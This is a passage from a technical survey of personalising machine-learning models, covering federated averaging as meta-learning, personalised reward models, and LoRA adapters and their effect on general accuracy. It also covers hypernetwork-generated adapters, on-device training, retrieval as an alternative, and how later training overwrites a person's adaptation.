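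The new objective doesn't account for people who don't fine-tune. A user with no data would have to use w = 0.8 as it is, with an average loss of 1.30 instead of 0.40. The objective also doesn't measure how well one person's copy works for others. Ben's copy gives Ana a loss of 2.82 if fine-tuning started from w = 0.8, and 0.52 if it started from w = 0.2.

### Why federated averaging comes close

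By the chain rule, the exact gradient of the new objective is each person's gradient at the fine-tuned weights, multiplied by a correction that depends on how sharply the loss curves. In the example, the correction is 0.2 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben. In a large network, the correction involves second derivatives, which take a lot of computing, so a first-order version leaves it out.

*Improving Federated Learning Personalization via Model Agnostic Meta Learning* (Jiang, Konečný and colleagues, 2019) points out that federated averaging already contains this first-order version. A device that takes K local steps sends back the sum of K gradients. The first gradient, computed at the shared weights, lowers the average loss. The second, computed after one local step, lowers the loss after one step of fine-tuning, and so on up to K − 1 steps. With a single local step, federated averaging lowers only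 the average loss.

Jiang and colleagues caution that splitting the update this way doesn't mean that federated averaging minimises the corresponding sum of objectives. In the example, it settles where Ana's and Ben's local changes cancel, at w = 0.2 with one local step, 0.27 with two and 0.47 with ten. More local steps move it towards 0.8, but it can never pass 0.5, the midpoint between their best weights. Even so, starting from 0.47 roughly halves the average loss after fine-tuning, from 0.21 to 0.11.

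They tested this on handwritten digits and letters from 3,400 writers. They trained shared models on data from 2,500 of them, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each of the other 900 writers' data. The table shows results after 500 rounds with five writers each, averaged over nine runs.

| Local passes per round | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Own accuracy after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 74.7% | 82.9% |
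| 5 | 80.3% | 87.1% |
| 10 | 78.8% | 88.2% |
| 20 | 74.3% | 87.8% |

Accuracy before fine-tuning varied by 3 to 5 points between runs, so the ordering in that column is unreliable. Accuracy for the writer after fine-tuning varied by 0.6 points or less. With 20 writers per round, the number of passes made little difference, and all four settings ended between 89.5% and 90.6%.

A cleaner comparison started from one trained model and continued its shared training in two ways. With one local step per round, accuracy was 83.2% before fine-tuning and own accuracy was 87.6% afterwards. With ten local steps, the figures were 81.2% and 88.6%. Ten steps are therefore better overall if more than about 68% of users will fine-tune.

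Jiang and colleagues also trained models on the pooled data in the ordinary way. Before fine-tuning, these models were about as accurate as the federated ones, but they gained much less from fine-tuning and diverged at the step size that worked best for the federated models. In a second task, predicting the next character in the text of Shakespeare's plays, fine-tuning barely helped any model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the next letter depends mostly on patterns of English that all the speakers in the plays share.

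Fallah and colleagues tested the new objective more directly, on photos of ten kinds of object divided unevenly among 50 simulated users. Each user took one fine-tuning step. With ten local steps per round, accuracy on users' own data was 40.5% after federated averaging, 47.0% with the first-order version and 50.4% with a closer approximation that estimates the correction. With four local steps and a fine-tuning step ten times larger, the scores were 36.0%, 25.3% and 46.3%, in the same order. The first-order version did badly there because it ignores the correction, which is close to 1 only when the fine-tuning step is small. The scores are all low, and Fallah and colleagues say the fine-tuning step used test data, so only the differences between methods are informative.

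### Training shared and personal models together

A developer can also train the personal models alongside the shared one. Ditto, which Tian Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains the shared model to minimise the average loss, as usual. Each device also trains a personal model on its own loss plus a penalty for distance from the current shared weights. The personal models do not affect the shared model.

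In pFedMe, unlike in Ditto, the personal networks influence the shared weights, which are chosen to minimise the penalised losses that the personal networks reach. *Towards Personalized Federated Learning* (2021), a survey, presents pFedMe as an extension of the meta-learning approach. If the penalty in the example is the squared distance from the shared weight, Ditto keeps the shared weight at 0.2 and the personal models end with an average loss of 0.083. With pFedMe, the shared weight moves to 0.38 and the average loss is 0.059.

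Adaptive mixtures blend personal and shared weights, as weight averaging does after fine-tuning, but they learn each person's γ during training and train the personal weights as part of the blend. The possible improvement is limited, at least in the setting of the shared-or-local theorem, because the better of the two extremes, shared or local, is already within a constant factor of the best possible error. Joint training also takes more computation and storage, because each device trains two networks and stores its personal one between rounds.

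### One starting point or several

When users hold opposite preferences, one option is to group similar users and train a separate shared model for each group. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether these group models are better starting points for fine-tuning. They trained reward models to predict which of two responses a user prefers, using adapters on a language model with half a billion weights.

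Their 40 simulated users preferred either elementary or PhD-level answers and either liked humour or didn't, with ten users for each of the four combinations. A second dataset contained 34 real annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Federated training ran for 400 rounds, with five users per round and 30 local steps each, and then every user fine-tuned a copy of the shared model. The table shows own accuracy on 50 new pairs per person.

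| Starting point | Simulated: before | Simulated: 10 steps | Simulated: 80 steps | Real: before | Real: 240 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained adapter | 49.20% | 49.95% | 58.05% | 51.24% | 54.59% |
| One model, pooled data | 51.80% | 53.70% | 55.40% | 58.06% | 61.00% |
| One pooled model per true group | 92.10% | 92.15% | 91.60% | – | – |
| Four federated models for learned clusters | 68.80% | 66.90% | 71.45% | 59.12% | 57.06% |
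| One federated model | 50.35% | 92.45% | 94.70% | 60.82% | 63.00% |

For the simulated users, the single federated model started out no better than guessing. After ten steps it matched models trained separately for each true group, and after 80 steps it was 3 points ahead. For the real annotators, it led pooled training by 2 points and the clustered models by 6. With 1,700 test pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the 2-point lead could be due to chance, but the 6-point lead probably isn't. With two larger language models, the single federated model led pooled training by 4 and 5 points.

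In Kim and colleagues' explanation, every user's model must detect whether a response is elementary or advanced, and users differ only in which they prefer. In a simplified version, the model's preference is u × v, where v is how strongly it detects the difference and u is the user's taste. Local training strengthens v on every device but pushes u up on half of them and down on the other half, so averaging leaves v strong and u near zero. Fine-tuning then mostly has to change u, and a few steps are enough because the gradient on u is proportional to v.

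Measurements after 200 rounds of training fit this account. The margin is the score of the response the user prefers minus the score of the other response. On pairs that the models initially got wrong, the average margin was −2.3 for the single federated model, −15.8 for the pooled model and −12.4 for the group models, so the last two were confidently wrong and had further to move. One fine-tuning step changed the federated model's gradient by about 10% on average, compared with 114% for the pooled model and 86% for the group models, so successive steps from the federated model pointed in nearly the same direction. Ten steps corrected 92% of the federated model's wrong answers, compared with 21% for the pooled model and 26% for the group models.

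The first author, Kim, tested the cause in a doctoral thesis, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (2026), by varying the number of local steps per round from 1 to 30 while keeping the total computation the same. With one local step, federated and pooled training gave similar results after fine-tuning. The advantage of federated training grew with the number of local steps, as expected from the argument by Jiang and colleagues.

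Opposite preferences cancel out only if they are about equally common. In a version with 30 users who preferred elementary answers and 10 who preferred advanced ones, the single federated model had an own accuracy of 61.8% after 200 rounds, and ten fine-tuning steps did not improve it. Its average margin on wrong answers was −27, which was too large for ten steps to reverse. Drawing users equally from each group in every round raised own accuracy after ten steps to 92.35%. Running ordinary federated averaging for 400 rounds instead raised it to 90.55%.

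Kim's thesis also tested unequal groups of 5, 15, 15 and 5 users, and the single model still performed best. Each taste still had 20 users for it and 20 against, so the balance on each point of disagreement seems to matter more than the sizes of the groups.

Neither study measured general accuracy, but for the simulated users it can be worked out from the design. On each point of style, half of all users want the opposite of what any one person wants, so a personal copy that is right 95% of the time for its owner should be right about 50% of the time across all users. The shared model was also right about 50% of the time on average, so fine-tuning raised accuracy for the owner by over 40 points on average without lowering average accuracy for everyone else. This was possible only because the shared model was no better than guessing overall. The gain differed between users because the shared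 model started well above 50% for some groups and well below it for others.

### Whether elaborate methods beat plain fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues' method, FedGD, discovers the groups and then samples evenly from them. For the simulated users with unequal groups, it did about as well as ordinary federated averaging after 80 fine-tuning steps (93.75% against 93.80%). For the real annotators, it scored 0.9 to 1.8 points higher than federated averaging across three language models. Its main benefit is faster adaptation, which matters if a phone can run only a few fine-tuning steps.

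The adapt-then-score objective has also brought modest gains with real people. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) built each user's reward model as a weighted sum of two shared scoring functions, so fine-tuning changes only two numbers per user. During shared training, the model takes one step on a tenth of a user's data, and the loss on the rest updates the starting point. They tested the method on 1,287 people with about six conversations each and on 40 annotators of summaries.

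Cai and colleagues report an improvement of about 1.5% over the best competing method, but their top version extracts its inputs with a newer reward model than most competitors used. With the older reward model those competitors used, own accuracy was 64.9% on the conversations, against 64.4% for a single model with no personalisation. On the summaries it was 68.8%, against 68.3% for the best competitor. Replacing adapt-then-score training with fitting each user's weights separately lowered accuracy on the conversations to 63.1%, below the model with no personalisation.

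Gains are larger in image recognition, though mainly under strong label shift. *Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers* (Yashwanth, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways of adapting a large pretrained image network. Most of them use prompts, which are small sets of trainable vectors that the network processes together with the image while its own weights stay fixed. The paper's own method keeps one vector per category, shared by all users, and blends the vectors for each photo according to which categories the photo resembles and how common each category is on that device.

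The table gives average own accuracy for 100 simulated users with photos in 100 categories.

| Method | Ten categories per user | Milder label shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared prompts in every layer | 85.15% | 88.60% |
| Separate prompts for each user | 75.37% | 80.10% |
| Prompts that a server generates for each user | 92.96% | 77.27% |
| Category prompts, blended by frequency | 95.46% | 88.75% |

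When each user had only ten categories, blending by frequency beat the shared prompts by 10 points, but under the milder shift the difference was within the noise. Much of the 10-point gain probably comes from knowing which ten categories to expect. The method also worked well for users who took no part in training, with 93.71% accuracy against 95.66% for participants. This shows that a new user can benefit immediately. It doesn't show how well one person's version works for another, because each new user was tested with their own category frequencies. The comparison also leaves out ordinary fine-tuning of the shared prompts.

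A reward model's accuracy for one person is only a stand-in for what users care about, which is the text that a chatbot produces. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) compared generated text with what users had written, and found that reward models up to 20 points apart in accuracy led to almost identical output quality. Users may therefore not notice a gain of one or two points from a better starting model.

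## A small set of extra weights for each person

Storing a full copy of the network for every user quickly becomes impractical. A language model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 GB at 16-bit precision, so a thousand copies would need about 14 TB. With adapters, the developer keeps the shared weights fixed and trains a small set of extra weights for each person, which requires storing one large network plus a few megabytes per user.

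### How LoRA works

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the most common kind of adapter for language models. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns a list of numbers x into a new list, Wx. LoRA replaces W with

W + s × BA,

where A is a matrix with r rows, B is a matrix with r columns and s is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B. The number r is the adapter's rank, and developers usually keep it small.

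Llama-2-7B has 7 billion weights and works with lists of 4,096 numbers, so a matrix W that maps one such list to another has 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million, weights. At rank 8, A and B have 8 × 4,096 weights each, or 65,536 in total, which is 0.4% as many as W. An adapter that covers two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers has 4.19 million weights and takes up about 8 MB.

For each input, A computes r numbers, and B adds r fixed patterns to the output, each scaled by one of those numbers. The output stays the same only if the scaled patterns cancel out or all r numbers are zero. That rarely happens, because general text shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with the person's text. An adapter trained on someone's emails therefore also changes how the model processes a recipe or a computer program.

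Freezing W guarantees that nobody else's model changes, but the general accuracy of the adapted copy can still fall. In the earlier example, the shared model predicts 2a, but the correct answer is 2a + b for Ana and 2a + c for Ben, so each has an error of 1. An adapter that adds b reduces Ana's error to 0. Ben never loads it, so his error stays at 1. But if he borrows Ana's phone, his error is 2, the same as if Ana had fine-tuned the whole network until it fitted her data perfectly. Ana can switch the adapter off to get the shared model back exactly.

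### Adapters trained on 150 search histories

*From Retrieval to Weights* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an adapter's benefit is specific to its owner. Volunteers exported their Google search histories, and the researchers downloaded the pages each person had visited. They machine-translated the English pages into German and removed duplicates and leftover page elements such as menus. They picked 150 of the 515 eligible people, with collections of widely varying size.

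They then trained one adapter per person on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 0.6 billion weights. The adapters used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that splits each weight matrix into a size and a direction and adjusts the two separately. Each adapter had rank 16, and training stopped once the loss on held-back pages from the same person no longer improved.

The adapters lowered the loss on their owners' unseen pages by 0.380 nats per token on average. A nat is the unit of loss measured with natural logarithms, so the typical next token became about 1.46 (e^0.380) times as probable. Wigbels and colleagues also tested each adapter on the unseen pages of 20 other participants. It fitted its owner's pages better than theirs by 0.107 nats per token.

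The gain on other people's pages was 0.380 − 0.107 = 0.273 nats, so about 72% of the improvement was general and 28% was specific to the owner.

On this measure, adapting the model to one person also made it better for everyone else. This is probably because such a small model still had a lot to learn about German web pages, and it could learn this from any participant's collection. The participants were also mostly young, female and highly educated, so they probably read about similar things, and some may have visited the same pages. Among more varied people, a smaller share of the improvement might carry over to others. Wigbels and colleagues compared the personal adapters only with the unadapted base model. A single adapter trained on everybody's pages might have given all 150 people most of the 0.273 nats.

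The researchers also tested whether an adapter makes the model answer questions the way the adapter's owner does. The participants had taken a test of 36 four-option general-knowledge questions. Twelve people failed its control questions, which left 138. The adapted models did no better than chance on a control set when they had to pick an option by its letter, so the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the options.

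Some options are probable simply because they are common phrases. To correct for this, Wigbels and colleagues subtracted the score each option gets after the word "Antwort:" ("Answer:") alone. The table uses the corrected scores.

| Measure | Shared model | With the person's adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's top option is the one the person chose | 33.7% | 32.9% |
| Model is right where the person was right, and wrong where the person was wrong | 50.3% | 47.0% |
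| Loss on the person's answers (random guessing gives 1.39) | 1.61 | 1.53 |
| Probability of the person's wrong answer, on questions the person got wrong | 27.4% | 23.0% |

The share of matching answers fell from 33.7% to 32.9%, which is within the noise. Without the correction, it appeared to rise from 27.1% to 32.1%, so that apparent gain came from a preference for common phrases. The loss on people's answers fell but was still worse than random guessing would give.

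The pattern arises because the adapters made correct answers more probable, even on questions that their owners had got wrong (last row). This moved the model away from its owner's mistakes. People don't remember everything they read, as the researchers point out, so a model trained on someone's reading can answer questions that the person can't. The researchers didn't try other people's adapters on the questions, and these might have matched a person's answers equally well.

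### How much of a private adapter is private

Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, compared the weights of adapters trained separately for different users of Llama-2-7B, looking for patterns in how the adapters change the model's outputs. Out of 4,096 possible directions, 32 learned from one group of users accounted for 54 to 68% of the squared size of the changes in other users' adapters, compared with 0.8% for random directions. The squared size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on accuracy, but the result suggests that separate adapters store much of the same information.

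Sui and colleagues therefore built LINEUP, a method in which users share almost all the parameters. It trains 32 small LoRA components of rank 4 on many users' data. For a new user, it uses their history to choose a shortlist of these components, then mixes four from the shortlist for each request. A shared correction, controlled by eight numbers, then adjusts the model's internal values. LINEUP trains only those eight numbers for the new user, compared with 4.19 million for a private adapter.

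They tested it on six tasks from LaMP, a benchmark that includes past records for each user. The shared model in the table was trained on the task with other users' data but has no information about the user being tested. Retrieval adds some of that user's past records to the prompt. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the generated text shares with what the person actually wrote.

| Task | Shared model | Retrieval | Private LoRA | LINEUP |
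| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movie tags (accuracy) | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| News categories (accuracy) | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Product ratings (average error, lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| News headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Titles of academic papers (ROUGE-1) | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| Rewritten tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

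LINEUP beat the private adapters on all six tasks, but little of its advantage came from the eight trained numbers. On movie tags, the shared components alone reached 63.4%, and adding the correction with its eight numbers raised that to 64.5%. Selecting the shortlist by the user's history mattered much more, since a random shortlist gave only 49.7%. With a single past record per user, LINEUP scored 80.6% on news categories and private adapters scored 79.3%.

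LINEUP also takes less storage than private adapters once there are at least 17 users. For 1,024 users, it needs about 151 MB, nearly all of it shared, while private adapters need 8.6 GB. The accuracy scores all come from users' own tasks, so they show that most of a private adapter is unnecessary for accuracy on those tasks, but not how either method affects general ability.

### Adapters and text unrelated to the user

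*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) measures general performance separately. Li gave simulated users 34 facts each, such as the name of their doctor, and trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on each user's facts for 1,500 steps. Li had trained the base model, which has 1.2 billion weights, on general web text. Before adaptation, its loss on unrelated web text was 0.73 bits per byte. The adapters more than tripled this loss, raising it by an average of 1.70 bits per byte over three repetitions with 20 users each. In the first repetition, the increase for individual users ranged from 0.44 to 3.74.

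The adapters recalled the stored facts 98.8% of the time on direct questions. But on indirect questions, which require some reasoning about the facts, they were right only 7.3% of the time, and 49 of the 60 adapted models did worse than the model without an adapter. The adapters had learned to complete particular sentences and had damaged the model's ability to use the information in other ways.

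Li repeated the test of indirect questions on four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The adapters improved the average, but left between 0 and 20% of users worse off. A stronger model can answer despite the disturbance, so a developer who tests a personal copy only on questions about its owner could miss damage to its performance on unrelated text.

The damage on the small model is probably close to a worst case. Training on 34 short facts, repeated until the model had seen thousands of examples, is likely to cause overfitting, and nothing in the method preserved performance on general text. Wigbels and colleagues trained on whole web pages and stopped when the loss on held-back data stopped improving, and the loss on other people's pages fell. The two studies also used different tests, since other participants' German pages resemble the training data more than Li's web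 text resembles a list of personal facts.

Li's alternative uses Engram, a type of language model with a built-in memory table. The model looks up the last few tokens of its input in the table and adds what it finds to its internal values. To store a fact, the developer changes only the table rows the model looks up for the relevant phrase. The model never uses those rows on text that doesn't contain the phrase, and the loss on unrelated text rose by 0.00005. A separate LoRA adapter, shared by all users and trained on other people's examples, teaches the model to reason with stored facts.

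The combination of the shared adapter and the table of users' facts answered 41.2% of indirect questions and did no worse than the base model in any of the 60 cases. The adapter raised the loss on unrelated text by 0.385 for everyone who uses it, and adding a user's facts to the table doesn't raise it further.

The table also has limits that an ordinary adapter doesn't. It responds to exact wording, so a fact stored under "My favorite spice is" doesn't help with "I love the spice" unless the developer stores it under both. With 100 facts per user on a smaller version of the model, the right answer came first 65% of the time with the table and 100% of the time with a LoRA adapter. The method works only on models whose pretraining included such a table.

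### Making an adapter without training on the phone

Ordinary fine-tuning takes several times more memory than running the model, which is a problem on a phone. Two 2026 studies avoid this problem in different ways.

In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, a hypernetwork, to generate the adapter. It takes a few examples of the user's writing and outputs the A and B matrices directly. The compute-heavy training happens once, on many users' data, and the phone only has to run the hypernetwork to produce an adapter.

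The researchers compared this method with one adapter shared by all users, putting examples in the prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning of a personal adapter. Every method could use up to eight examples from each test user. The table gives average ROUGE-1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 100, for the billion-weight Gemma 3 model with rank-32 adapters.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | Titles of academic papers |
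| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared adapter | 33.41 | 26.86 | 41.85 |
| Shared adapter with the user's examples in the prompt | 33.81 | 26.66 | 41.69 |
| Personal adapter, fine-tuned | 33.51 | 26.94 | 41.91 |
| Personal adapter from the hypernetwork | 34.79 | 28.23 | 42.29 |

The hypernetwork's adapters did best, improving the score on reviews for 87% of users, but the gains were small. Fine-tuning took only two steps on eight examples, so the comparison shows that a hypernetwork makes better use of very little data, but it doesn't show that one would beat a fully trained personal adapter.

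Augenstein and colleagues also gave each user an adapter made from somebody else's reviews, which measures general accuracy directly. At rank 32, a stranger's adapter lowered the score by 0.31 points, from the shared adapter's 33.41 to 33.10, while a person's own adapter raised it by 1.38. A personal adapter is therefore worthwhile if accuracy for its owner gets more than about 18% of the weight and accuracy for everyone else gets the rest. At rank 4, the gain was 1.02 points and the loss 1.13, so the threshold was 53%.

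The hypernetwork learned from other users which traits tend to go together, so it works for people who resemble them. Augenstein and colleagues expect it to work badly for very unusual users, and suggest that only actual fine-tuning would help those people much.

In *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the phone without computing gradients. Their system, MobileSpec, makes small random changes to the model, checks which ones make the user's records more probable, and moves the weights in that direction. It splits each weight matrix into blocks of columns, breaks each block down into a set of patterns with a strength for each, and trains only the strengths, rather than using LoRA. For a model with 8 billion weights, this is 1.25 million numbers, or 5 MB, per user, and the shared weights don't change.

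On an iPhone 16 Pro, training for one user on the movie-tagging task took 10.4 hours. The loss on held-back records fell from 0.85 to 0.19. The adapted model answered 8 of 15 new questions correctly and the shared model answered 5, a difference that could easily be luck. On a server, with many users, the method nearly doubled the shared model's accuracy on movie tags. It also beat personal LoRA adapters trained with gradients, both at tagging movies and at rewriting tweets.

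These scores, too, come from the tasks that the models were trained for. MobileSpec reduces the risk of losing general ability because the phone loads the extra weights only for the task they belong to and runs the plain shared model for everything else. This works when the phone can tell which task it is running. A personal writing style should apply to everything the user writes, so there is no point at which the phone could switch the extra weights off.

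### Whether a low rank limits forgetting

The argument for LoRA as a safeguard is that it can change the model only a little. Wigbels and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Dan Biderman and colleagues, in which LoRA learned less new material than full fine-tuning but also disturbed the model's existing behaviour less. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Curth, Lawrence and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on puzzles about family relationships. The models kept their general ability to model language under a more constrained training setup but not under a less constrained one.

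In Li's experiments, raising the shared adapter's rank from 16 to 64 increased its damage to unrelated text from about 0.39 to about 1.04 bits per byte and made the answers to indirect questions worse. When Li trained nearly all of the model's weights on about 2,000 short questions and answers, the loss on unrelated text rose from 0.73 to 4.42. The training data differed, so the last result isn't strictly comparable with the others, but the damage increased with the number of weights trained, as the argument for low rank predicts.

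However, a low rank limits only the number of directions in which an output can change, not how far it can change. Doubling every number in B doubles the change and leaves the rank the same. Long training on narrow data can therefore do a lot of damage through a small adapter, as happened with Li's simulated users. Dong and colleagues also found their "personalization tax" in models they fine-tuned with LoRA.

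In *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune models that handle both text and images, training each on seven tasks in a row, such as answering questions about medical images. They also tracked scores on general tests that were not part of the training. One model, JanusPro, fell from 24.92 to 15.72 on MMMU, which asks university-level questions about images. Its score on another general test, MMBench, dropped sharply after a caption-writing task, then recovered almost completely during later tasks.

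The researchers think the captioning task harmed the model's ability to follow instructions. The scores support this because the starting score was already about what guessing gives on a four-option test, and a model that falls well below that has probably stopped answering in the required form. Chameleon, a different model with the same kind of adapter, improved from 37.63 to 63.36 on MMBench. General scores after LoRA training therefore depended heavily on the model and the order of the tasks.

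Augenstein and colleagues' results with other people's adapters don't settle the question either. A stranger's rank-4 adapter did more harm than a rank-32 one as measured by ROUGE-1, but slightly less as measured by loss, which rose by 0.091 with rank 4 and 0.110 with rank 32.

Neither Curth and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues trained on one person's data. The evidence suggests that a low rank usually reduces forgetting compared with training every weight on the same data, but that the length of training and the choice of data can have a larger effect. A developer can also use the protections described earlier, such as replay or a penalty on changes in the outputs, when training an adapter, because they work through the training loss and don't depend on which weights are trained.

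### Putting the person's data in the prompt instead

Retrieval keeps the person's records as ordinary text. For each request, a search program finds the most similar records and adds them to the prompt. The weights never change, so accuracy for other users does not drop, and the model returns to normal for that person as soon as the records are removed from the prompt. However, the model has to process extra text with every request.

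An early comparison, *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning...* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), tested retrieval and personal LoRA adapters on seven LaMP datasets. Retrieval improved results by an average of 14.92% over a model with no personal data, and a personal adapter improved them by 1.07%. Using both gave a 15.98% improvement, almost exactly the sum of the two.

The adapters helped more for users with more data, which suggests that most users had too little. They helped most with writing email subject lines. Those emails come from a private collection, so they are unlikely to have been in the model's pretraining data.

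In the newer LaMP results from Sui and colleagues, by contrast, private adapters did better than retrieval on every task except news categorization. Averaged over the six tasks in their table, retrieval improved on the shared model by about 7% and private adapters by about 15%.

Much of the difference is probably due to the starting points. To protect privacy, Salemi and Zamani trained each adapter only on its owner's data, so the model had to learn both the task and the person from a handful of records. Sui and colleagues started from a model that had already learned the task from other users, so the private adapter only had to learn how this user differs.

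Small models can also make poor use of examples in the prompt. Augenstein and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter specifically to use them. On Reddit posts, the score still fell from 26.68 without examples to 23.06 with them, and only 3% of users were better off. In the search-history study by Wigbels and colleagues, adding the five most relevant passages from the person's pages to each question didn't bring the model's answers any closer to the person's.

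Li compared retrieval with the memory table as the number of stored facts grew. With 34 facts, a larger model with retrieval answered 55 to 57% of indirect questions, and the table with the shared adapter answered 44%. Retrieval fell behind beyond about 100 facts because the search found all the facts a question needed less often, dropping from 62% of the time among 34 facts to 9% among 1,000.

But the test favored the memory table, which still held only the user's own 34 facts. The search program also had to look through facts from other simulated users, which a personal store wouldn't normally contain. When Li put 1,000 facts for a single user into a table, its first answer was right only 35% of the time. So both methods get worse as facts accumulate, and the experiment doesn't show which gets worse faster.

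Adapters and retrieval also suit different kinds of information. An adapter can learn a style that shows in everything a person writes, while retrieval is better suited to facts such as a doctor's name or next week's appointment, which may change and matter only when someone asks about them. Tan and colleagues found that their trained weights improved results on all six LaMP tasks even when both the adapted and shared models had a retrieved record in the prompt, so a developer can use both methods.

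### When later training overwrites a person's adaptation

A developer might try to save more space by training one adapter on each user in turn. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of sequential training by teaching four models 19 visual concepts, one after another, with 6 to 10 images per concept. Each model used a single LoRA adapter for all its training. After each concept, they had the model draw the first one again and scored the result.

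By the end, the main quality score for the first concept had fallen by 84 to 90%, depending on the model. In Chameleon it went from 0.46 to 0.06, and in BAGEL from 0.81 to 0.09. A separate score for visual quality fell sharply in three of the four models, for example from 0.68 to 0.06 in Chameleon, but only from 0.86 to 0.49 in BAGEL. BAGEL still produced plausible pictures, but they no longer showed the particular thing it had learned. The similarity between Chameleon's pictures and the original images fell less, from 0.80 to 0.51, and the match between its pictures and the text prompt barely changed.

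The concepts were small, specific and added late, as a person's data would be, but they were not actual personal data. Wang and colleagues suggest that a concept learned from a handful of images ends up in a few densely used weights, which the next concept then overwrites. Abilities from pretraining degraded much less. When the researchers trained Chameleon on the seven question-answering and captioning tasks instead, the quality of its personalised images fell by 16.5 points and that of its ordinary images by 5.8. BAGEL uses separate weights for producing and understanding images, and its personalised images were almost unaffected.

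Li's memory table has a similar weakness if many users share it. If two users both store a fact under "My doctor's name is", they write to the same rows, and the later fact replaces the earlier one. Li avoids this by keeping each user's rows in a separate file and loading them only for that user's requests.

Separate adapters prevent users from overwriting one another, but an update to the shared model can still make it less accurate for a person, because an adapter's changes fit only the weights it was trained on. In the one-weight model, the shared weight is 0, the person's best weight is 1, and the adapter adds 1. If the developer releases a new shared model with a weight of 0.3, the old adapter brings the total to 1.3, and the person's loss rises from 0 to 0.09. That is still better than the loss of 0.49 without the adapter. If the new shared weight is 0.6, the loss is 0.36 with the old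 adapter and 0.16 without it, so the adapter makes the model worse for its owner.

When the shared model is updated, the developer can keep the old one running, which means storing and maintaining several versions, or retrain every adapter, which requires keeping the personal data. On a phone, with a method as slow as MobileSpec, retraining would take another night for each update. A hypernetwork only has to produce a new adapter, but the developer must first train a new hypernetwork for the new model. Records kept for retrieval can be used with the new model immediately. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, early exposure to specialised data helped skills survive later training, but this is hardly an option here because the adapter's owner usually becomes a user after the shared model is finished.
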